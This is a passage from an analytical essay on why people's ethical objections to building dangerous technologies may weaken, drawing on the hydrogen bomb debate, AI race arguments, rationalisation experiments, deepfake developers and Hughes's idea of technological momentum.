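Let L be 100, another invented number, and take the person who put the moral cost at 120. At p = 0.2, even a rival certain to succeed would not change the decision, because the left side would reach only 16. At p = 0.9, the person goes ahead once q is above about 0.42. A strong objector can therefore reverse the decision without changing values, but only if the project is likely to work and the rival is a serious threat.

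These two conditions tend to occur together, because a breakthrough at one lab is evidence that others can solve the problem too. The next table keeps M at 120 and shows what happens if the breakthrough raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.6.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | −2 | −9 |
| q = 0.6 | 8 | 36 |

It takes both changes to pass 20. This makes it hard to tell whether feasibility or competition caused a reversal, since the same news can raise both.

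How much a breakthrough reveals about rivals depends on how it came about. In a 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews got partly declassified (*The H-Bomb*, 1990), Bethe wrote that the Teller-Ulam design owed so much to accident that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. If he was right, American success should have raised q only a little.

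AI is probably different. Allan Dafoe, then Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that AI breakthroughs often have a natural time window. They can't come before computing is cheap enough, and they are unlikely to come much later, because by then many people can afford to experiment. If he is right, a lab that finds something new should expect others to find it fairly soon.

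### Why early promises are cheap

At p = 0.2, a lab that gives its moral objection a weight of 60 loses nothing by promising never to build the capability, because it would not have built it anyway. A lab that gives its objection a weight of 120 would make the same promise. So might a lab with no moral objection, since it would only break even on the project. Outsiders therefore learn very little from the promise about how strongly the lab objects. At p = 0.9, the first lab gives up 16 by keeping the promise, which is the 36 it could have gained minus the 20 it would have spent. If a lab still holds back at that point, outsiders have better evidence of how strongly it objects.

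Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even when everyone agrees on the goal and the goal never changes. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will not build dams to protect any houses there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

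Their other example, patents, is closer to a lab's situation. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it. The promise has already had its effect, and only the disadvantage of keeping it remains. A lab's promise to forgo a capability may likewise help it recruit cautious researchers and reassure regulators. By the time the capability is within reach, the researchers have joined and the regulators may have turned to something else.

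Kydland and Prescott argued that the problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions, not because policymakers are shortsighted. A lab's later managers are in much the same position as those policymakers.

Unlike the homebuilders on the flood plain, who see through the government's announcement, the people reassured by a lab's early promise are mainly those who haven't thought about its future incentives. A public that understood those incentives would see through the promise too, so the lab would gain little by making it. A lab may also keep its word because breaking it would damage its reputation by more than 16, or because some device binds its rivals as well.

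### Competition without a change of mind

The model describes one decision-maker's calculation, while Dafoe looks at many groups over a long time. Historians who reject the idea that technology controls society often say that it only opens a door. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any group can ignore a useful technology at first, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

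Under this account, everyone can keep their objections. Suppose five companies refuse to sell some product and a sixth sells it, takes their customers and hires most of the new engineers. Most people in the industry will then work for a company that sells the product, although the other five companies may object as much as ever. This resembles replacement, except that the turnover happens between organisations rather than within one.

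Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and the country lost the technology for about 200 years. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. He also cites Britain's small local power stations, which suited a preference for local control until the Second World War made them too expensive. Both cases are about the survival of a way of life, and neither shows that the original objectors changed their minds.

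The Japanese case also shows how long a group can resist a technology. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined in modern times, though he thought it still mattered. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion.

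People usually react to competition before it hurts them, which Dafoe acknowledges is a difficulty for his argument. When a government adopts a weapon because it expects to fall behind, an observer could equally attribute the decision to an ideology of military greatness. Expected competition can also be imaginary, so anyone who cites a rival as a reason to build should have to show that the competition is real in that case.

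### Is the rival close?

The value of q has to come from evidence about the rival, and that evidence can mislead. The Soviets did have a hydrogen bomb programme, and York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, wrote that both countries began high-priority work at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. But the discovery that Fuchs had been a spy, which was among the things that most alarmed Washington, was poor evidence that the Soviets were close. Fuchs knew the 1946 design, but Bethe's memorandum said later calculations had shown that every important point of it was wrong, so the Soviets would have wasted their effort if they had followed it. American officials could not have known this when Truman signed his March 1950 order, although Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that Los Alamos could have done the calculations earlier.

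American companies and officials name China most often as their rival in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, reported fears that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead, as openly downloadable Chinese models close the gap. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports.

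These claims are compatible, since a country can be close behind without racing. The evidence about China's aims comes mostly from public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret programme. But a single lab's nearest rivals may be other American labs, whose actions are hard to predict from China's intentions.

### Does building first prevent the loss?

The model assumed that one's own success prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, then the strong objector with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 gets 9 instead of 36 and should refuse. People who say "someone else will build it anyway" often overlook that the more certain others are to succeed, the less likely getting there first is to stop them.

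The advisers of 1949 thought the United States did not need a hydrogen bomb to answer a Soviet one, because its atomic bombs could already do so. York argued that the country could safely have waited, even in the worst plausible case. In that case, the Soviets test their bomb in November 1955, as they did, and the Americans, alarmed by an earlier Soviet test in 1953, get theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. He concluded that a few months either way would not have mattered, because going from a working prototype to a large stockpile takes years and American production capacity was greater.

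The case for racing in AI usually assumes a much larger L. Its supporters think the first country with AI that matches the best human experts at everything could dominate all the others. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Leopold Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. This is a good reason to want a lead, but only if the leader slows down when it needs to.

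In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring domination. The leader might need to be far ahead, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging its development. The winner might also lose control of what it had built, and so cause one catastrophe while preventing another. Katzke and Futerman develop the point about control in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it. These arguments do not show that L is small, but they weaken the inference that we must build the system because we must not lose.

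### Does building speed the rival up?

The relevant q is the rival's chance of success if one holds back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is 0.3 if one holds back but 0.6 if one builds, because the rival becomes alarmed or learns from the work. The objector with M = 120 and p = 0.9 expects to lose 30 by holding back and 44 by building, and so should hold back. Someone who used 0.6 as q would wrongly go ahead.

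The advisers of 1949 saw this danger, and six of them wrote that it would be much better for humanity if nobody showed that a hydrogen bomb could work. York thought the American test of 1952 spurred the Soviets by proving that a much better design existed, and that the test's fallout may have given them useful clues. Bethe agreed about the fallout in an interview with Hirsch and Mathews, who found firmer evidence about Britain, whose scientists learned from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. In the preface to his 1976 book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York wrote that American policies had made the arms race move substantially faster than the country's security required.

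In AI, whether racing provokes a rival depends partly on the kind of contest they are in. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the score for a two-sided race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring domination. With these new scores, a country gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race.

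They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race. *The Manhattan Trap* calls a similar situation a trust dilemma, because each side races only if it believes the other will. On this view, loud talk of a race can start one. The argument is plausible, but it relies on assumed payoffs. A government that values domination more highly than the paper assumes would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

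### Objections that are not costs

Some people would reject the whole calculation. Fermi and Rabi thought it wrong on principle even to begin a hydrogen bomb programme. A large M would misrepresent their view, because a prohibition rules out the act whatever the results, while a big enough benefit or a frightening enough rival can outweigh any finite M. Making M infinite does not solve the problem, because the formula gives no answer if the rival's success might also mean human extinction and somebody calls that loss infinite too.

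In the model, harm done by a rival also counts the same as harm one does oneself. But someone who believes "we should not be the ones to build this" can accept that a rival will probably build it and still see no reason to go first. Others care strongly about who holds the weapon. Kenneth Ford, who joined the hydrogen bomb project as a young physicist, recalled in an account published by the National Security Archive that he considered America "a moral nation that could be trusted with powerful weapons" and did not think the same of the Soviet Union.

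The values in the model have to come from what people said beforehand, because anyone can find numbers after the event that make a reversal look consistent, even one by a person who really did give up a principle. This matters because a defender of the model could argue that few prohibitions turn out to be absolute, and that people who abandon one must have had a finite M all along. Compton's letter of 1945 is unusually helpful because it states a preference for defeat over a victory won with the hydrogen bomb, which means that B − M + L is below zero. With those values, no p or q could have justified building it. By the time he supported the bomb two or three years later, he must have come to see defeat as worse or the bomb as less terrible, unless he had never quite meant what he wrote.

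## The pull of an elegant solution, and rationalising afterwards

The model in the previous section kept the moral cost M fixed, and a reversal counted as erosion only if something made M fall. Psychology suggests two ways M could fall. An attractive solution might make someone stop thinking about an objection, or people might rationalise, judging something more acceptable because it has become likely or has already happened.

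### Elegance, usefulness and prestige

Technical sweetness is the appeal of a solution's elegance, apart from its usefulness. Mathematicians, for example, prefer a one-page proof of a theorem to an existing long one, even though the short proof establishes nothing new. This motive differs from the wish for prestige because people drawn to elegance still want to see how a problem is solved when somebody else will get the credit.

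The appeal of an elegant design is hard to separate from the appeal of a practical one, because an elegant design often has less in it that can go wrong and so is more likely to work. A physicist who warmed to the hydrogen bomb in 1951 could have been responding to the elegance of the Teller-Ulam design or to its practicality.

Oppenheimer's claim also depends on people being attracted to the solution rather than the problem. A hard problem can fascinate people for decades before anyone solves it, so that fascination can't explain why an objection would weaken when the capability becomes feasible.

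Someone can enjoy the work so much that they do it while thinking it just as wrong as before. In the model, their enjoyment adds to B and M stays the same. Enjoyment erodes their objection only if they come to think the work less wrong, or stop thinking about whether it is wrong.

### Sakharov's account of his motives

Andrei Sakharov tried in his memoirs to explain, "not least to myself", why he had worked so hard on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the passages reprinted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he says that the chance to do "superb physics" was one reason. He remembered the thermonuclear reaction, which powers the stars, as "already within my grasp, taking shape right on my desk". But he says he could easily have found another problem in theoretical physics to keep him amused, and that his main reason was an "inner certainty that this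 work was indispensable" to his country and to peace.

The order of events supports him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Sakharov turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he did not want to leave fundamental science or his mentor, Igor Tamm. He joined the hydrogen bomb work in June 1948, when the government assigned Tamm to it. At that point nobody knew whether such a bomb was possible. Sakharov soon saw that the design under study lacked promise and proposed a new one. So his love of physics at first kept him out of weapons work, and he found the idea that excited him only after he had joined.

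Sakharov's case therefore shows how strong the attraction can be, but not that it erodes ethical objections. The news of Hiroshima had made his knees buckle, but his reasons for refusing in 1946 and 1947 were not moral, and he had stated no ethical objection that the appeal of the physics could weaken.

Sakharov's objections came later. According to sakharov.space, his fear for the future grew with the power of the bombs he created, and he realised that their use "would lie entirely outside our control". By the late 1950s he was arguing against atmospheric nuclear tests because of the harm from fallout. This partly fits Oppenheimer's remark, since Sakharov built the weapon first and argued afterwards. However, he kept working on weapons, and in 1962 he sat between Khrushchev and Brezhnev at a Kremlin banquet in honour of his work on a new bomb, as the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*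 recounts. He left weapons research only in July 1968, when the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him.

Sakharov also described rationalising, though about the Soviet state rather than the bomb. He mourned Stalin in 1953 despite knowing of arrests, torture and starvation. He later thought he had been "creating an illusory world to justify myself" because he had already given so much to the cause. A critic could suspect him of doing the same about the weapons work, which he believed to the end of his life had been necessary. The memoir doesn't settle whether he did, because he believed the work was necessary before he made sacrifices for it, and either the original belief or the sacrifices would have led him to keep believing it.

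### Hinton and Altman

Geoffrey Hinton has stated this motive plainly. He expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and after a conference at the Royal Society in 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he thought it would not do good. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports the exchange and notes that he smiled awkwardly as he said this.

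In the same conversation Hinton said that he expected AI, meaning a machine with general human-level intelligence, "no sooner than 2070". His attraction to the problem explains why he kept working despite his worries, but it did not depend on feasibility, since he felt it while he thought a solution was more than fifty years away. His worries were also easy to live with at the time, because he did not expect to see what he feared.

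When Hinton left Google in 2023, the New York Times recalled his habit of paraphrasing Oppenheimer and added, "He does not say that anymore." The passage, which the blogger ayjay reproduced, is the reporter's observation, not a statement by Hinton. Hinton did say, as quoted in NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender*, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

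By 2026 Hinton thought AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime and put the chance that it would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. His objection had grown stronger as the technology came closer. The work still appealed to him, and at the event Lichtenberg covered, he was visibly delighted that an AI had just proved a theorem by an unexpected route. But he is one man, and he spoke out after he had made his discoveries and left his employer, when he had much less to lose than a researcher in the middle of a career.

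Sam Altman has also paraphrased Oppenheimer, but without the phrase "technically sweet." "Technology happens because it is possible," he told the New York Times. The newspaper printed the remark in 2023, but Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023) traces it to a 2019 interview. That was three years before ChatGPT, so he was not explaining a success after the fact. Unlike Oppenheimer's remark, Altman's doesn't mention people, and it is more a prediction than an admission of what tempted him.

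### Liking what seems likely

People's memories of their motives are poor evidence of cause and effect, and experiments can provide better evidence. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when they think it is more likely. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each questionnaire began with an invented forecast attributed to a group of experts. The five versions ranged from Al Gore winning by 51 percent to 43, through a tie, to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them on a nine-point scale.

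Republicans rated Bush higher when the forecast favoured him, and also rated Gore higher when it favoured Gore. Democrats also rated Gore higher when the forecast favoured him, but they rated Bush only slightly higher when it favoured Bush, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents who belonged to neither party showed no effect.

The forecasts were flawed because telling people that a candidate will win also tells them that he is popular. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Each student read about either a rise or a cut, which was either very large or very small. The more likely a large change was said to be, the better students rated it, even when it was a rise. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of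 small changes.

These effects were small compared with the effect of what people already wanted. The test statistics Kay and colleagues published imply that in the election survey, with the other factors set aside, party accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in each candidate's ratings and the forecast for 4 to 6 percent. The estimates are rough, since only about 17 students read each version of the tuition question. Rationalisation of this size could change a close decision, but it would not by itself make someone want a capability they had thought monstrous.

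The effect appeared only where people had a stake in the outcome, so it could affect committed objectors inside a lab too. But Kay and colleagues cite a rival prediction from Elster and Loewenstein, who argued in 1992 that people dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely. The students facing a large fee rise did not react that way, but Hinton seems to have.

### When the change takes effect

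Kay's participants reacted to a forecast. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) used three field studies to examine what happens when an expected change arrives.

The first concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. Residents surveyed just after the ban took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. The two groups contained different people, so differences in who responded could explain some of the gap.

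The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked them twice what share of their smoking they did in those places. Smokers whose second survey came before the ban gave much the same answer both times, while those whose second survey came after it gave a lower figure than they had at first. Laurin interprets this to mean that they adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem like a smaller loss.

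Laurin preregistered the third study, filing the plan and analysis in advance, and surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration, and within three days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. The shift appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump had performed badly on the day. It also appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, which counts against new information as the explanation. The study's weakness is that it had no comparison group, because Trump became president for everyone at once.

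Laurin's third study supports the general idea behind Kay's experiments in a new setting, but it is not a direct replication because the trigger was an event rather than a change in the odds. The size of such shifts seems to vary by issue. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

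If smokers revise their memory of their own habits soon after a ban begins, a scientist may well misremember how firmly he objected to a weapon several years earlier. This is another reason to trust Oppenheimer's October 1949 letter over his 1954 testimony.

None of the participants in these studies had brought about the thing they were judging, whereas a researcher at a lab helps to build it. Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" for what people do when they have acted themselves and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. Older experiments on cognitive dissonance, which Kay and colleagues review, found that people raise their opinion of an option once they have chosen it. Builders might therefore rationalise more than voters do. But Laurin's earlier research found that people rationalise what they feel stuck with, and someone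 who could still stop a project is not stuck with it. A builder who believes the technology is coming anyway may feel just as stuck as a voter.

### How deepfake developers explained themselves

That belief was common among the eleven developers, all men, whom Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. The developers belonged to a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The project publicly opposes pornography made without the subject's consent, which a 2019 study found to be 96 percent of deepfakes online.

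An anonymous Reddit user had released the original face-swapping code before the current leaders took over, and many participants concluded that stopping their own work would only delay things. One said that deepfakes would come about "whether or not I participated". Another said that a ban would not work because "this genie's out of the bottle".

They were right that other tools existed, but this shows only that somebody would make deepfakes, not how many people would. One participant thought restrictions built into the software would stop a lot of users, because those who wanted pornography were not interested in how the program worked and would not know how to disable the restrictions. The leaders decided against restrictions because they expected someone to release a copy without them, and thought users would then move to a community with no ethical rules. Their argument about consequences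 is serious and could be correct.

The developers acted on their objection without changing the software. They refused technical help to people making pornography and banned some who asked for it. But one leader admitted that crash reports sometimes showed him pornographic uses. He tried not to read those details, and he used the reports anyway because "I want to make the software better." This is the closest the interviews come to showing the appeal of technical work overriding an objection, though fixing crashes also makes the software more useful, so that appeal may not have been his only motive.

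The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people violate their own standards without feeling that they have. They may shift responsibility to someone else, treat their own part as too small to matter, or describe the conduct in milder words. The interviews contain examples of each. One contributor compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting. Several thought their own contribution made no difference. Some professional creators had started to say "synthetic media" to escape the stigma of the word "deepfake". Their arguments may still be right, since a convenient reason can also be true. In disengagement, unlike erosion, the person still holds the standard and would say so in a survey, but it no longer affects the work.

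Some participants thought critics were too worried about deepfakes, because a realistic one took so much effort to make. That reason holds only while deepfakes are hard to make. Making them has since become much easier, so anyone who sincerely gave that reason should be more worried now than in 2022. If they are not, they have adjusted their view to fit the technology instead of following their own reasoning.

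The interviews can't show whether anyone's objection had weakened, because Widder and colleagues talked to people after the technology existed, and only to those who had joined. They would have missed a programmer who found deepfakes too repugnant to join. The developers also had an excuse that most frontier labs lack, because they could not control copies of their code, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can. One participant made this point, noting that deepfake apps run this way had filters for nude pictures.

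People at AI companies nevertheless use a similar argument. Garrison Lovely's Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) describes the reasoning within labs as "if we don't, someone else will do it", and less responsibly. The deepfake developers didn't make that claim about responsibility, which turns building into a duty. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) likewise described founders who feared AI and justified building it because they believed only they could keep it safe. They may be sincere, but at most one of them can be right.

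### What a study inside a lab would have to measure

Attitudes to a bottle ban are very different from a decision to build, and neither Kay's experiments nor Laurin's varied the elegance of a solution. To isolate the effect of technical sweetness, a researcher would need to compare an elegant and a clumsy route to the same capability that cost the same and were equally likely to work. In AI, a natural comparison is between a clever new method and simply using more computing power.

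Researchers could start by showing staff invented cases about a capability that many of them object to. The cases would vary the chance of success (20 or 90 percent) and the method (elegant or clumsy). If opposition is lower when only the method is more elegant, the elegance is reducing it. If opposition is lower when only the odds are better, people may be rationalising. Researchers would have to ask how wrong the project is separately from whether the company should go ahead, since better odds alone can change the second answer.

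People have nothing at stake when they answer questions about invented cases, so the more important study would follow a real project and begin before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Chappidi and Singh collected reasons for abandoning AI projects, but a test for erosion needs the same people's reasons at two times. At the start, staff would write down their objections, what would change their minds, and how likely they thought their own lab and its rivals were to succeed. The researcher would ask them again within days of a breakthrough and once more some months later. If their views shifted sharply within days, with no new argument, that would look like rationalisation, while a change that followed a particular safety finding would look more like revision.

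Labs often restrict knowledge of sensitive projects to a few teams, so colleagues who had not yet heard of the breakthrough could serve as a comparison group. The researcher would also have to keep interviewing people who left. Otherwise the average strength of objection could fall because the strongest objectors had resigned. Since someone can disengage without changing their stated view, the study should also record behaviour, such as whether objectors ask for a transfer or turn down a bonus tied to the project.

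The researcher would have to keep individual answers from the employer, or staff would give safe ones. The study would also need enough people. Suppose the true effect explained 5 percent of the variation in people's views, about as much as the forecasts did in Kay's election survey. A simple comparison of two groups would then need about 150 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few secret lab projects would be known to that many people, so the researcher would probably have to combine results from several projects, and perhaps several labs.

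## Technological momentum and the claim that can becomes must

The American historian Thomas Hughes thought that a large technical system could become harder to control from outside as it acquired staff, money, buildings and contracts, whatever the people around it came to think. He called this technological momentum. If he was right, a company's commitment to forgo a capability could weaken over several years even without a breakthrough.

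### Young systems and old ones

Hughes introduced the idea in a 1969 essay on the German chemical industry and developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. He used "system" to cover institutions as well as machines, so the electrical system included turbines, power lines, utility companies, investment banks, regulators and the university departments that trained engineers.

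Society has a lot of influence over the shape of a technological system while the system is young. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compared the electricity supplies of Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with several large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner's home and office might use different kinds of electricity. British engineers were as good as American ones and knew that larger systems would be cheaper. But Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity supply within old parish and county boundaries, because local governments could not regulate or buy a company that spread beyond their area.

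Once a system has grown, it influences society more than society influences it. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how this happens as engineers acquire skills useful mainly in that system, manufacturers build factories for its special parts, and banks tie up their money in it. Hughes added the government agencies, professional societies and schools that "shape and are shaped by the technical core of the system". All of these groups then have their own reasons to keep it going.

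The same attachments can keep a company away from a new technology. The inventor Elmer Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line it had invested heavily in, so he often had to set up a new company to make his inventions. Momentum therefore favours the capabilities that use what an organisation already has, and may work against the rest.

### Petrol from coal

In his 1969 essay, Hughes traced German work from 1898 to 1933 on the hydrogenation of coal, which means adding hydrogen to it under high pressure to make liquid fuel. The chemist Friedrich Bergius patented the idea in 1913. That year, the chemical company BASF began to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, also at high pressure. It gained expertise that few companies had and looked for other ways to use it. According to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*, the company began making methanol at high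 pressure in 1923, and in 1927 it sent out its first tank car of petrol made from coal from its works at Leuna.

Carl Bosch, who ran BASF, was a driving force behind the 1925 merger that created the chemical giant IG Farben. BASF's *A Troubled Chapter in German Industrial History* says that he wanted the merger partly to secure the fuel project, which needed a lot of capital. In June 1926 he decided to build a large plant, and engineers then spent until about 1932 testing and improving the process. A document in the Nuremberg trial records published by the Mazal Library describes Bosch and his colleague Carl Krauch shortening every deadline they could, despite the disapproval of people who thought only about the business. Its writer asked historians to imagine that the Leuna plant had still been unfinished when the world economic crisis came, and that the company had dropped the project.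 This illustrates Hughes's point, because a finished plant is much harder to abandon than a plan. It also shows that Bosch and Krauch created much of the momentum themselves through their impatience.

The fuel lost money despite some government protection. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* reports that Germany raised the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton in April 1930. In another of the Mazal Library records, a witness at Nuremberg testified that the Nazi official Gottfried Feder had asked whether the company could make more fuel. The witness said he had told Feder that Leuna had to limit its output to 100,000 tons for financial reasons.

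Nazi newspapers had attacked the synthetic fuel programme, and the party had attacked IG Farben as part of an imaginary Jewish financial conspiracy. Bosch was close to a liberal party, criticised Nazi antisemitism and had publicly rejected autarky, the policy of making Germany self-sufficient. But two IG Farben men visited Hitler in 1932, and on 14 December 1933 the new government guaranteed the company a price and a sales volume for its petrol, according to the tribunal's account in the Mazal Library.

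Bosch's rejection of autarky gave way when the Nazis were in power and the company had a large, loss-making plant that suited their plans. Technical success doesn't explain the change, since Leuna had already been producing petrol for six years, and apparently no one had answered his reasons. BASF says that IG Farben came to terms with the Nazis "out of calculation", and that Bosch personally continued to reject their racist policies. He seems to have kept at least some of his objections while running a company that no longer acted on them.

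IG Farben may have had an alternative. The fuel industry might have collapsed without its relationship with the Nazi government, but the company made most of its profit from dyes and pharmaceuticals and could probably have survived closing its fuel business. Momentum explains why its managers badly wanted a buyer for synthetic petrol, but they still chose to sell to that government.

The distinction matters because momentum can also serve as an excuse. The Swedish study *Syntetisk bensin* notes that Hughes began his essay with the Nuremberg trial of IG Farben's leaders. In 1941 one of them, Otto Ambros, picked a site near Auschwitz for a synthetic rubber plant and argued for using prisoners from the camp. About 25,000 people died in connection with that plant. The company's earlier investment in high-pressure chemistry may help explain why it was making synthetic rubber for the regime, but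 it did not require anyone to build the plant with slave labour.

Even this industry did not last. According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*, Germany produced about 18 million tons of synthetic fuel by hydrogenation between 1939 and 1945, and production ended after the war because the Allies prohibited it at the Potsdam conference. Few companies will face an outside power as strong as an occupying army. But large systems also decline in peacetime, and Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds those three later phases to the ones Hughes described.

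### Momentum, determinism and the imperative

Momentum is easy to confuse with two stronger ideas, and each has different consequences for a promise to hold back.

| Idea | Claim | What it implies for the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Technological determinism | Technology is the ultimate cause of social change | It will make little difference in the long run |
| Technological momentum | Large, established systems become hard to redirect | It is easier to keep early than late |
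| Technological imperative | What can be built will be built, or ought to be | It will fail, or is a mistake, once the thing is feasible |

Determinism's best-known slogan is Karl Marx's line that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. The line opens the debate in Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection that includes an essay by Hughes on momentum. The Frailest Thing's review of the collection, also titled *Does Technology Drive History?*, says that Hughes wanted a position between determinism and social constructivism, the view that social groups and their interests shape technology. He thought that each was partly right and that the balance between them changes as a system ages.

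London's electricity is evidence against determinism, because engineers there had the same technology as in Chicago but ended up with a very different system. American reformers' failed predictions about electricity are further evidence. In the 1920s, they expected electric power to break up the industrial cities. Henry Ford converted old mills near Detroit into small hydroelectric factories, one with only 17 workers, and gave the workers time off for planting and harvest. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, people who already had a stake in big cities and factories used electricity for lifts, underground railways and street lighting, which packed more people into the cities. The reformers were right that electricity could disperse industry, but they overlooked who would be in a position to use it.

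The technological imperative concerns a single capability and can take hold before anyone has built facilities or hired staff around it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a bleak version, without recommending it, in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954. He argued that modern societies adopt the most efficient technique available and that moral judgment has almost no influence on the outcome. Hasan Ozbekhan, who wrote about planning, complained in his 1968 essay *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"* that planners had started to treat feasibility as a reason to act. His title reverses the principle philosophers usually state, that "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

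The mathematician John von Neumann had more practical reasons for thinking prohibition would fail. In a 1955 essay quoted by Clancy (2024) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he argued that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. He thought a society could stop one harmful technology for good only by stopping all technological progress. He added that prohibition would go against "the whole ethos of the industrial age".

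Clancy reads von Neumann as saying that people would have to muddle through and adapt. Von Neumann did not conclude that they ought to build whatever they could. Clancy also thinks a few years' delay may be worth more now than von Neumann supposed, because the order in which technologies arrive could matter a great deal if AI is about to transform the world. This is a good reply to anyone who treats delay as failure. A company that holds back a dangerous product for five years has not prevented it, but other people may have used those years to prepare.

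### From "it will be built" to "we should build it"

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb often said that it "had to be built". Galison and Bernstein point out that the phrase could be a prediction or an instruction. They distinguish abstract, political and competitive forms of the imperative behind it.

Edward Teller argued for the abstract form of the claim. He thought that nobody could stop the work, because science by its nature pursues whatever it can discover, and that trying to stop it was immoral. The second claim doesn't follow from the first and fits poorly with it. If the bomb was coming whatever anyone did, Teller had no need to spend years recruiting physicists and lobbying for a second weapons laboratory. His efforts make sense only if people could affect when the bomb arrived or who had it first. He had conceded part of this in his 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that opponents could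 "retard its completion by some years".

In its political form, the argument is that scientists have a duty to the public to find out which weapons are possible, and the elected government decides what to do with them. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, compared physicists to a cancer specialist, who shows people what the disease does without wanting it to spread. Some supporters also believed that demonstrating the hydrogen bomb's power was the best way to make sure nobody used it. A strength of the argument from duty is that it doesn't depend on the bomb being inevitable. But Bradbury's comparison works only if the bomb would have appeared anyway, because cancer exists whether or not anyone studies it, while a hydrogen bomb has to be built.

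That is the starting point of the competitive form, which needs four steps:

1. If the bomb is feasible, either the United States or the Soviet Union will build it.
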